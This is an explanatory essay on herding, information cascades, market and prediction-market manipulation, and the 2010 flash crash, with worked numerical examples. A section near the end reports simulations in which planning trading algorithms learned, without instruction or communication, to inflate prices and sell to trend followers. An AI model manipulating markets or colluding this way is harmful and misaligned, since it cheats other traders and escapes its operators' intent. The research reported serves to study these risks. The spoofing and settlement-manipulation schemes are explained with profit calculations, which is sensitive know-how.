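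With a probability of 85%, nothing has happened, the asset is worth $50, and all traders are noise traders, who buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability. With a probability of 15%, an event has moved the value to $100 or zero, each equally likely. Each trader then has a 95% chance of being informed, with a signal that is right 70% of the time, and is otherwise a noise trader. Informed traders know that an event has happened, because otherwise they would have no signal, but the market makers do not.

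If the value has risen, the probability that the next trader buys is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 / 3, or about 0.68. If it has fallen, the probability is about 0.30. After two purchases in a row, the market makers can calculate the following:

| Possibility | Starting probability | Probability of each purchase | Product after two purchases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | 0.85 | 0.333 | 0.094 | 69% |
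| Value has risen to $100 | 0.075 | 0.682 | 0.035 | 26% |
| Value has fallen to zero | 0.075 | 0.302 | 0.007 | 5% |

They set the price at $60.29. An informed trader can cross out the first row, so he considers a rise about five times as likely as a fall. Even if his own signal is unfavourable, he values the asset at $68.64. He therefore buys against his own signal, which is herding. (After a single purchase he would still have sold.)

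An informed trader would make this third purchase with either signal, so it carries no information about the direction of the change. But purchases are much more likely if an event has occurred than if it has not, so the market makers treat this one as evidence of an event and raise the price to $68.87. This is 23 cents more than the asset is worth to a trader with an unfavourable signal, so the next such trader sells and the herd ends. The purchasing agent is in the market makers' position when it doesn't know whether anything has happened to the component. It can reasonably infer from a herd that something probably has, even when the later trades contain no evidence about what happened.

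In this model herding does not move prices very far. Palazzo's lecture slides, *Herding in Financial Markets* (2011), summarise Avery and Zemsky's proofs that the price movement during a spell of herding has an upper limit, which is low if few traders are informed or their signals are weak. As events become rarer, herding becomes almost certain, and when signals are right 70% of the time, the herd is wrong between 16% and 30% of the time. The lower figure matches the one in the supplier example, because a price that hardly moves is almost a fixed cost.

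Larger distortions require a third uncertainty, about how well informed the other traders are. Market makers may then mistake a run of trades by poorly informed people for trades by experts, though Palazzo notes that the price strays far only under extreme assumptions. Park and Sabourian, whose later paper he also covers, found that large price moves and herding can occur together under less extreme conditions. This depends on some traders having signals that make both extreme outcomes more likely than the middle one. An example would be a tip that a company is about to announce something important, if the tip didn't say what but hinted slightly that the news was good or bad. Herding by these traders can also last, because the more purchases there have been, the more sales it takes to stop the buying.

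### What people do in experiments

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested both versions of the market with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, who traded in groups of eight. In each period, before a computer picked one of them to trade, they all stated what they would do with a favourable signal and with an unfavourable one. The researchers could therefore observe herding directly, by seeing who would buy with either signal after a run of purchases.

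In the version where everyone knew that an event had occurred, the professionals seldom herded, as the theory predicts. Some traded against the trend regardless of their signal, which the theory does not explain. When the event was uncertain, Cipriani and Guarino found more herding, though less than the theory predicts, and the trading against the trend disappeared. In both versions, participants sometimes chose not to trade. The model's market makers leave the price unchanged when someone abstains, so the price never reflects that person's information.

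Hansen and Lee, who later placed language models in the same market, report that the professionals followed their own signals in only 46% to 51% of decisions and disregarded them in about 20%. The professionals' trades were therefore weaker evidence than they would be under the model. The experiment is small, but it gives an agent reason to revise its beliefs somewhat less after an ordinary trade than the formula specifies.

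Experiments without a price show people making the opposite mistake to herding. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 meta-study in which Georg Weizsäcker pooled many experiments like the supplier example. Participants followed their own signals more often than was best for them, given how the people before them had actually behaved. A later analysis with more data and a modified method found the same tendency, but weaker, and another study found it only when a person's own signal conflicted with what others had done.

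The design of the experiments may explain part of this finding. In the standard version, a lead of two is enough to justify following, and a lead of one makes either choice reasonable, so participants can hardly follow others too much. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, removed this restriction. Their participants saw how many earlier people had invested in a project, but not how many had declined or how many had gone before. Participants with an unfavourable signal should invest after seeing four investments in groups of 10, and after seeing seven in groups of 19. They often failed to do so, which matches the earlier results.

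But when they saw no investments, participants in these larger groups declined to invest more often than not. This was a mistake for those with a favourable signal, because they might have been first in line, in which case the absence of investments carried no information. The purchasing agent faces the same difficulty on an exchange that displays completed purchases but not the buyers who looked and left. People can therefore give too much weight to others' inaction, even though they can also give too little to others' actions.

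Agranov and colleagues asked whether copying can help even when it adds no information. Their participants, in groups of eight, had to guess whether an urn contained six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Each participant saw one new ball in each of 20 rounds. In one version they also saw everyone else's balls, and in another they saw everyone's past guesses as well. The guesses added no evidence beyond the balls, yet participants who saw them did better, apparently because other people had already done some of the counting. They relied on other people's guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, and participants with high and low scores on an IQ test both benefited.

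In two further versions, participants saw only their own balls. Those who could also see others' guesses did significantly better than those who could not, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone's balls were visible, larger groups did better. Observing more people therefore helped only when their evidence was visible too. Cascades had less chance to form here than in the supplier example, because every participant received new evidence in each round and could correct an early mistake.

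### The first rise and the second

A price can also mislead people who learn from it if they forget that others are learning from it too. Bastianello and Fontanier (2025), in *Partial Equilibrium Thinking, Extrapolation, and Bubbles*, describe investors who see a share price rise without knowing why. They assume better-informed traders have received good news, so they buy, and the price rises again. A rational investor would recognise the second rise as the delayed response of people like himself and infer nothing more from it. Partial equilibrium thinkers take it as a sign of more good news and buy again.

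The following simplified calculation uses Bastianello and Fontanier's model, in which the price is a weighted average of informed and uninformed traders' beliefs, minus a discount for risk. The weights depend on the informed traders' edge, which is their combined confidence divided by that of the uninformed traders. The edge is larger when there are more informed traders or when they know more. With an edge of 2, informed traders' beliefs have a weight of two-thirds.

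Suppose the informed traders learn something that makes the share worth $1.00 more. Their buying raises the price by 67 cents. Uninformed traders know that informed buying moves the price by two-thirds of the news's value, so they correctly infer that the news is worth $1.00. Their own buying adds the remaining 33 cents, and the price now fully reflects the news.

| Rise | Size | News a rational trader infers | News a partial equilibrium thinker infers |
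|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 cents | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Second | 33 cents | none | 50 cents |
| Third | 17 cents | does not occur | 25 cents |
| Fourth | 8 cents | does not occur | 13 cents |

Each rise after the second is half as large as the one before, and the price ends up $1.33 higher instead of $1.00. With an edge of 1.25, the same news would raise the price by $2.78. With an edge of 1 or less, the rises would never shrink, and the simplified price would have no limit.

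According to Bastianello and Fontanier, informed traders usually have a large advantage because professionals understand ordinary news, such as an earnings report, sooner than everyone else. This advantage shrinks after a "displacement", such as a new technology whose consequences nobody can yet judge. Informed traders then trade less aggressively, uninformed traders' beliefs influence the price more, and a bubble can form. As informed traders learn more, they regain their advantage, the feedback between prices and beliefs weakens, and the price falls back. The theory fits evidence that the same retail investors trade against recent price movements in gold but with them in cryptocurrency.

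If experienced traders think other traders are rational and the mispricing will soon disappear, they trade against it, and no such bubble develops. If they realise others will keep misreading the price, they buy to sell later at a higher price, and the bubble grows. An unexplained rise may therefore include purchases by people who know the asset is overpriced.

### Ignoring others and counting evidence twice

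The same habit can lead people to follow others too little in some experiments and lead these investors to learn too much from a price. Suppose an agent treats every approval of the supplier as half a test result. After two approvals, it trusts them too little, giving the supplier a 70% chance of being good when the right figure is 84%. After twelve, it trusts them too much, giving a chance of more than 99% when the right figure is still 84%.

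Ignoring other agents does limited harm. An agent that relies only on its own test is right 70% of the time instead of 84%, and its decision at least gives useful information to whoever comes next. Double counting can do no harm at first, because an agent that is overconfident in the supplier makes the same decision as a well-calibrated one. The harm comes when the agent decides how much to order or receives contrary evidence. Suppose a laboratory whose reports are right 90% of the time finds the supplier bad. The correct odds that the supplier is good fall from 49:9 to about 3:5, or 38%, and the agent should reject it. An agent that had counted twelve approvals as twelve separate tests would have started from odds of 26,000:1 and would still accept the supplier after the report.

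Avoiding double counting sometimes means moving in the opposite direction from the earliest agents. Suppose that each agent has one piece of evidence about a component's value, measured in dollars above or below $10, and that the best estimate adds all the pieces together. Four agents report their own evidence at the same moment, and the total is +$2. Four more then each report this $2 plus their own evidence. If their own pieces add up to −$1, their reports total 4 × $2 − $1 = $7. A ninth agent that adds all eight reports gets $9, but the correct total is $1. It can find this by subtracting three times the earlier total of $2 from the later total of $7. If the later reports stay the same, higher first reports should therefore lower its estimate.

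People rarely do this. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants moved four at a time and would have done much better on average by ignoring their predecessors altogether. An agent that cannot work out who has copied whom may therefore do better using only its own evidence, even though it gives up some useful information.

Followers can also add information. In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) studied agents who see only the last few choices and don't know how long a run has lasted. In one case of their model, a fifth of agents know whether a risky product is worth adopting, half of all agents have such low costs that they adopt it regardless, and everyone sees the last two choices. If uninformed agents with high costs never imitate, two adoptions in a row are 1.44 times as likely when the product is good as when it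 is bad. If these agents always adopt after seeing two adoptions, the ratio rises to 1.60. Imitation makes runs longer, and a run of adoptions is more likely to continue when the product is good, because an informed agent with high costs would refuse a bad product and end the run.

Nobody in the supplier cascade would have refused, so its length added no information. The purchasing agent can likewise ask whether those who traded after the component's price began to fall would have sold even if their private information had been good. A program that sells automatically as the price drops, like those of the portfolio insurers in 1987, would have. If a large customer with its own test laboratory could have bought at $9.20 but chose to sell, its decision deserves some weight, even though it came late.

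## When does faking a signal pay, and how long does the effect last?

A late sale by a customer with its own laboratory is good evidence only if the customer cares about the price it gets. A customer that wants other buyers to think less of the component may deliberately sell too cheaply and expect to make the money back elsewhere. An observer who suspects manipulation should ask where that money could come from.

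### Posing as an informed trader

Suppose a share trades at $100 and each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model. A trader with no private information buys 1,000 shares in small pieces. The price climbs to $105, so he pays $102.50 on average. When he sells the shares in small pieces, the price slides back to $100 and he again averages $102.50, so he gains nothing and has paid fees on both the purchase and the sale.

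The scheme becomes profitable if other people buy in between. Let g be the further rise that followers cause for each dollar of the first rise. With g = 0.4, the price goes from $105 to $107 before the trader starts selling. His sales push it down to $102, so he receives $104.50 on average and earns $2 a share. In general, if he trades Q shares and each one moves the price by λ, his profit before fees is

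gλQ²

which is $2,000 here and zero if nobody follows.

In *Stock-Price Manipulation*, Allen and Gale (1992) proved that an uninformed trader can profit even if everyone else is rational, as long as the others think he might be informed. As an illustration with numbers not taken from the paper, suppose three-quarters of large buyers know that a $100 share will soon be worth $112, and the rest are manipulators who know nothing. When investors notice a large purchase, they should value the share at 0.75 × $112 + 0.25 × $100 = $109. A manipulator who bought for less before they noticed can sell to them at a gain. If manipulators become as common as informed buyers, investors should value the share at only $106, and the gain shrinks. Faking a signal therefore works best where most signals of that kind have been genuine.

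Displaying an order costs less than trading. Suppose the component exchange normally shows offers to sell about 400 units near the market price, and somebody adds an offer to sell 5,000 at $10.05. Other agents conclude that a large holder wants to sell, and they lower their own prices. The manipulator buys 500 units from them at $9.90, cancels the large offer, and is $50 ahead when the price returns to $10. This is called spoofing, and American law explicitly bans it on futures markets. The manipulator's main risk is that somebody accepts the large offer before he cancels it. Honest traders also cancel many of their orders as conditions change, so a cancellation is only weak evidence of spoofing. But an agent should give standing orders less weight than completed trades, which cost somebody money.

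### When the false price becomes true

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows how a speculator can profit by manipulating a share price to change a company's plans. Suppose a company's shares are worth $12 if it builds a factory and $10 if it does not. The managers watch the share price because traders may know something about demand that they don't. A speculator with no information borrows shares and sells them at an average of $11.50. The price falls, and the managers take this as bad news and cancel the factory. The shares are now worth $10, so the speculator can buy them back at about that price, return them, and keep roughly $1.50 a share.

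The scheme works only when the speculator pushes the price down. If he pushed it up, he might persuade the managers to build a factory they shouldn't, but he would then own shares in a company that had wasted its money.

The price in this example never recovers, so waiting for a reversal would not expose the manipulation. The purchasing agent's company could similarly keep a price from recovering. If it takes the fall to $8.80 as a sign that the component is becoming obsolete and redesigns its product to do without the part, demand drops and the low price becomes correct.

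### Moving a price that another contract pays on

A manipulator can also lose money in one market to win more in another. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. It settled the contract using a price oracle, a data feed that supplies asset prices to automated financial programs. The oracle combined prices from many exchanges, but arbitrage keeps those prices close together, so a trader could move the result by trading on one large exchange.

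Suppose a trader paid $1,600 for 20,000 contracts, at 8 cents each, on the side that is behind. Just before the close, he buys $1 million of Bitcoin to lift its price over the line. He sells it soon afterwards at a price 0.05% worse, losing $500. If this works a third of the time, the contracts pay about $6,700 on average. Bitcoin's median move over five minutes was only 0.066%, so its price was often close to the line.

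Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window rose by about 50%, compared with the months before any such contracts existed. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract was still priced near even, so a push could most easily decide the result. About a quarter of the final price move in those windows reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the other windows. Ordinary news is an unlikely explanation, because there is no reason for it to arrive at five-minute intervals or for its effect on prices to fade within ten seconds.

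They then labeled as manipulated the 10% of windows in which trading at the end was most lopsided relative to earlier in the same window.

| Price of the favoured side shortly before the close | Underdog won, ordinary windows | Underdog won, large late push in its favour | The same, after the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% | 24% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% | 16% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% | 23% |
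| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% | 12% |
| 90–100 cents | 1% | 34% | 2.5% |

The third column alone does not establish manipulation, since a late burst of honest buying would also help the underdog. The obvious innocent explanation is hedging, because a market maker who has sold many contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises may buy Bitcoin to protect itself. Dai and colleagues reply that a contract priced above 90 cents hardly responds to small changes in Bitcoin, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge, yet late pushes overturned a third of those results. A hedger would also have bought gradually as its exposure grew, instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

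The last column reflects a rule change. In August 2026 Polymarket began to use an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then counted for only a sixth as much, so such pushes stopped deciding results. More importantly, the extra burst of trading in near-even windows disappeared, as one would expect if traders had been using it to influence the result.

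The evidence about individual traders is weaker. The study labelled 821 accounts as manipulators because they had each made at least $2,000 in manipulated windows. Together they made $8.2 million in those windows and roughly broke even elsewhere. But some of the biggest winners among 243,000 accounts will just have been lucky. A similar group made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the rule change and $8,000 in an equal period after it. Profits due to luck would also have fallen, but probably not by as much.

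A late purchase is weaker evidence of a high value if it might be an attempt to push up the price. In the study's model, an asset is equally likely to have a high or a low value. Each order has, say, a 30% chance of coming from an informed trader and is otherwise random. One early sale lowers the probability of a high value to 35%, and a later purchase would normally raise it back to 50%. If there is a 10% chance that the later order comes from a manipulator who would buy regardless, the purchase raises it only to 47%. Market makers who allow for this can charge late buyers less, because those buyers are less likely to be informed. This makes the market easier to trade in but its price less informative.

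This correction hurts ordinary buyers of the contract. Market makers cannot tell them from manipulators, so whenever somebody buys a contract that pays out if Bitcoin rises, the market makers give less weight to late purchases of Bitcoin. In one example, a buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that now pays out only 47% of the time.

A longer contract is harder to manipulate, because ordinary trading is more likely to have moved the price far from the line by the end. When fifteen-minute contracts with the same settlement rule closed, the late imbalance rose by only about 7%, and the price did not quickly reverse.

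### Can a manipulator make a price more accurate?

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued that manipulators may make prices more accurate, because their trades add to the noise that makes information worth buying.

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, an informed trader expected to earn $5,000, and twice that when the noise doubled. Suppose that becoming informed costs $7,000. Without a manipulator nobody pays, and the price contains no private information. If a manipulator arrives whose direction nobody can predict, and his trades double the noise, one person pays the $7,000, and the price comes to reflect half of what he learns. (A second person would stay out, because two informed traders would earn only about $4,700 each.)

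If other traders know which way the manipulator wants to push the price, they can subtract his expected purchases from the order flow, much as buyers in 1987 could have subtracted hedging sales if those had been announced in advance. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator's average target therefore has no effect on the price, and only his unpredictable deviations from that average act as noise.

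This argument holds only if market makers know that manipulation is possible. Otherwise, they will move the price too far in response to a manipulator's trades. Someone with enough money to trade against the manipulator must also notice the false price while there is still time to correct it and doing so is worth the trouble.

Pushing the price in the last ten seconds of a five-minute contract leaves other traders no time to correct it. In Dai and colleagues' model, the manipulator makes the last trade before settlement, which an informed trader might otherwise have made, and no new informed traders can enter. They can enter in Hanson and Oprea's model, which largely explains why the two models give opposite results for how manipulation affects accuracy.

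### Experiments with real traders

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the optimistic view in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006) by paying some participants in laboratory markets extra for raising the price. These participants made higher offers, but the others allowed for the bias and became less willing to buy, so the price was about as accurate as without manipulators. Hanson and Oprea's conditions were easy to meet in this experiment because participants in a small laboratory market have little else to pay attention to.

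In a less reassuring laboratory study, Veiga and Vorsatz added a trading robot that had no information about the asset, bought shares at the start of each period and sold them later. When the asset's true value was low, the last price was higher with the robot than without it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where people bet in a play currency convertible into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet the probability up by 5 percentage points in the first group, bet it down by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. The bets created a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which would have been about zero without them because the markets were randomly assigned.

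| Time since the bets | Remaining gap | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the effect therefore remained after two months. This is less surprising given how little a trader would have earned by correcting the price. Manifold's prices come from an automatic market maker that holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. The price of a "yes" share is n / (n + y), and in the most common version each trade keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If both reserves are 1,000, a manipulator who raises the price from 50% to 55% spends about 106 units of the currency on 201 shares. If the true probability is 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units, so the manipulator loses about 5 units. Whoever moves the price back can expect to gain the same 5 units, which were worth five cents.

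The experiment excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 units, or $2, to move. It is good evidence that small distortions last where nobody has much reason to correct them, but weak evidence about a market where a correction would earn thousands of dollars.

Traders corrected prices faster in markets where one would expect more attention. After a week, they had undone 33% of the gap in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus covered the same question and 23% elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance. Traders may reasonably suppose that whoever moved the price knew something, unless an outside estimate gives them a reason to think the price is wrong.

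Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that paid out in real dollars, this time with 4-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank over six days but never closed. Among markets with some trading in the day before the bet, the correction was about as large with dollars (43%) as with the charity currency (51%), though the stakes were still small.

The effect of fake bets at a racetrack wore off much sooner. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and according to Rasooly and Rozzi, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors learn the result the same afternoon and may largely agree on what the odds should be, while someone who bets against a false price on next year's election has to tie up money for months.

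### What simulations add

Simulations can vary a manipulator's wealth in ways that would be too expensive with real money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a very rich bettor with a fixed and mistaken opinion. The whale needed about 40% of the market's money to distort the price meaningfully.

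They also derived a formula for the distortion. Suppose each bettor's demand is proportional to his budget times the difference between his estimate and the price m. The whale has a share ρ of the money and an estimate W, and the others' estimates average out to the true value η. Purchases and sales balance when

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

which gives

m − η = ρ(W − η)

The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. If the true probability is 50% and a whale with 30% of the money believes it is 70%, the whale raises the price to 56%.

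The 40% figure comes from one simulation and is not a threshold in the formula. In that simulation, the whale's estimate was only 10 points too high, so even 40% of the money moved the price by about 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A whale with a more extreme estimate could move the price as far with a smaller share of the money. The formula also holds the whale's share fixed, but a real whale who keeps buying at bad prices will tend to lose money to better-informed bettors.

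In the same simulations, the price recovered from a distortion at about the same speed whether the other bettors gave the market price a small or moderate weight in their own estimates. When they relied entirely on the market price, it recovered more slowly and began to oscillate. *Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics* (Waldhausen and Griffin, 2025) also found, in a mathematical model, that traders with outsized buying power can start a bubble by changing what others believe, especially if traders also communicate privately.

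In *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation*, Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero (2026) reran Veiga and Vorsatz's laboratory study with virtual traders to see whether the results would match. They gave each trader a level of experience and three personality traits, including resistance to stress. A match would support this way of modelling traders, but it would not be new evidence about how people respond to a manipulator.

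### Two large election bettors

In 2012 one trader on Intrade, a prediction market based in Ireland, bet heavily that Mitt Romney would defeat Barack Obama. Rothschild and Sethi studied the exchange's records in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016) and found that this trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign, and lost close to $4 million. In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket. Smart and colleagues note that this temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. The French trader won, and told the Wall Street Journal that the bets were based on private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

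The election results are poor evidence that the first was a manipulator and the second an informed trader. Suppose a bettor with good private polls backs the winner 70% of the time and a manipulator does so 50% of the time. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, a win raises the probability of good polls only to 58%, and a loss lowers it only to 38%.

In both years, an observer could see before the vote that the candidate's price was higher than on other exchanges. This looks suspicious because someone who only wants to profit should buy where the price is lowest, but a sincere buyer may have had no cheaper option. The British exchange Betfair did not accept American customers, so an American who believed in Romney could not have used it. In 2024, few other markets could take $45 million without an even bigger jump in the price.

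The bettors' ways of placing orders are somewhat more informative. A manipulator wants the price to move, while an informed trader wants to buy before it does. The Intrade trader's large standing orders at times kept Romney's price from falling, which fits an attempt to make the race look close. $4 million would have been cheap as campaign spending. Rothschild and Sethi considered manipulation a plausible explanation, though trading records cannot establish intent. The French trader split the bets among several accounts, which makes sense for someone trying to hide a purchase from the market but could also make one person's opinion look like that of several people.

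Outsiders could also learn more before the election about the trading on Polymarket than on Intrade. Only Intrade could connect the 2012 orders to a single account, and Rothschild and Sethi obtained the records after the election. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, and in October 2024 journalists reported that several large accounts seemed to be linked. Polymarket then said that one French trader controlled them and that it had found no manipulation. Outsiders still could not check the private polls.

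An observer who knows a bettor's share of the money but not the motive can still calculate a range of forecasts. Suppose a contract is at 60%, and a bettor with 30% of the money acts as if the probability were 80%. In Smart and colleagues' formula, the others' average estimate is then (60 − 0.3 × 80) / 0.7, or about 51%. The right forecast is 51% if the large bettor knows nothing, 60% if the bettor's opinion deserves as much weight per dollar as everyone else's, and higher than 60% if the bettor has good private polls. The range is rough because the 80% is a guess, but an agent that needs a forecast today can use it without deciding whether the bettor is honest.

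### Algorithms that learn to lead the trend

The human manipulators described so far acted deliberately. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied whether trading algorithms can learn to manipulate without being told to. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that the algorithms learn by trial and error. Each keeps a table of the expected profit from every action in every situation, tries different actions, and updates the table after each outcome.

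In the researchers' first project, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which kept profits high for all of them. When the market had little noise, they did this by punishing deviations, all trading aggressively once the price passed a certain threshold. When the market was noisy, they stopped using aggressive strategies after a few bad results. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both, the price reflected less of the algorithms' information.

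The second project used algorithms that could also plan, meaning that they anticipated how an action now would change the situations they faced later. The simulated market included trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. When the asset's true value rose, the planning algorithms bought until the price was well above that value, then sold to the trend followers as the price came back down. The planning algorithms did this without communicating with each other. Algorithms that could not plan did not produce this pattern.

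*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this kind of cooperation is difficult. First, each participant can earn more by selling before the others. In the example with the $100 share, suppose two algorithms bought 500 shares each and the followers have pushed the price up to $107. If both sell at the same pace, each earns $1,000. If one sells everything first, it earns $1,625 and the other earns only $375. Second, the threat of punishment is weak if no large bubble has formed, because there is little to lose. The algorithms still learned rules, based on price thresholds, that kept them cooperating.

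They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong. This may be because the profit, gλQ², is proportional to g, the followers' response, and fees exceed the profit when g is too small.

These simulations do not establish that algorithms manipulate any real market. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over better than those of experiments on people, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. But a real market may differ from the simulated one. Real trend followers can change their rules after enough losses, and outsiders with more capital can bet against a bubble sooner than the simulated outsiders, whose capacity to do so was limited. A purchasing agent that orders more components whenever the price starts to climb, and never checks how those orders turned out, would be more like the simulated followers.

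## What happened when automated systems met sudden price moves?

Trading programs with fixed rules have also met sudden price moves in real markets, and investigators could examine the trading records after the worst episodes. They know most about the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share indexes were already down about 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that further drop almost as quickly.

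### The selling program of May 6, 2010

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed what followed in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

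Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. Heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, so this rule normally keeps a large seller from overwhelming the market. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If volume then rises to 50,000 because intermediaries are trading with each other, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived.

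Something like this seems to have happened on May 6. According to the joint report, in the last 14 seconds before the futures exchange paused trading, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes that day. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using methods that also accounted for price and time.

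### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini that week. They looked for intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day but hold little at any time. They classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, as Market Makers. On the three days before the crash, the High Frequency Traders accounted for about a third of all trading.

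High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and Market Makers never more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the two groups could absorb less than a fifth of the difference. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably buying futures and selling the corresponding shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

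Kirilenko and colleagues compared the intermediaries' holdings with the price second by second to find out whether their trading behaviour changed. On the earlier days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. This pattern did not change significantly during the crash, although Market Makers' pattern did. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped considerably further. These are correlations, and the study does not claim that either group's trades caused the price changes, since trades and prices affect each other.

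The high-frequency trades contained information about prices, but only for the next few seconds. On the three days before the crash, the price one second after these traders bought was higher by an average of 17% of a tick (the smallest possible price change), or about $2 on a contract worth $50,000. An agent that saw them selling on May 6 could reasonably have expected a lower price a second later, but it would have learned almost nothing about what American companies were worth.

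### Firms that did not believe the prices

Many firms that traded individual shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. As the fall spread from futures to shares, these systems stopped. According to interviews in the joint report, staff then asked whether the prices might come from faulty data. Some of the New York Stock Exchange's price feeds were in fact delayed that afternoon.

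Firms also worried that exchanges would later cancel trades at extreme prices. Suppose a firm buys shares that look far too cheap and sells futures to protect itself against a further fall. If the exchange cancels the share purchase, the firm still has the futures position and loses money when the market recovers. So even a firm that was sure the shares were too cheap could have good reason not to buy them.

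Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others left the market. Each decision was defensible, but together they left some shares with almost no genuine offers to buy. Customers' orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as one cent that dealers had posted only because the rules required a quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, as the cautious firms had feared.

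The selling program did harm because it treated trading volume as a sign that buyers were available. The firms that withdrew because they distrusted the prices also did harm. They were largely right, since many of the prices were nonsense, but prices can't recover until people are willing to trade against them.

### What caused the crash, and what ended it

The joint report focused on the large sale but did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

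The timing of the sale suggests that its size alone does not explain the price. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. According to regulators' early findings, described in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm finished selling at 2:51. It must therefore have sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, considerably faster than before, while the price was rising. The sale could still have started the crash, because the same amount of selling lowers the price more when few buyers are left.

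Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival accounts. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the large seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's orders and found that half were market orders, which trade immediately. They also argued that the usual link between the price of the futures and the price of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found an abnormal imbalance in order flow in the hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile before the program began.

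In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing the E-mini on several days, including May 6. The CFTC alleged that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea does not establish that the fake orders caused the fall. By the CFTC's own account, he had switched off his spoofing program about five minutes before the futures market reached its low.

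At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini, less than 1% of the number that morning. The next trades would have taken the price outside a preset range, so an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order could execute. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

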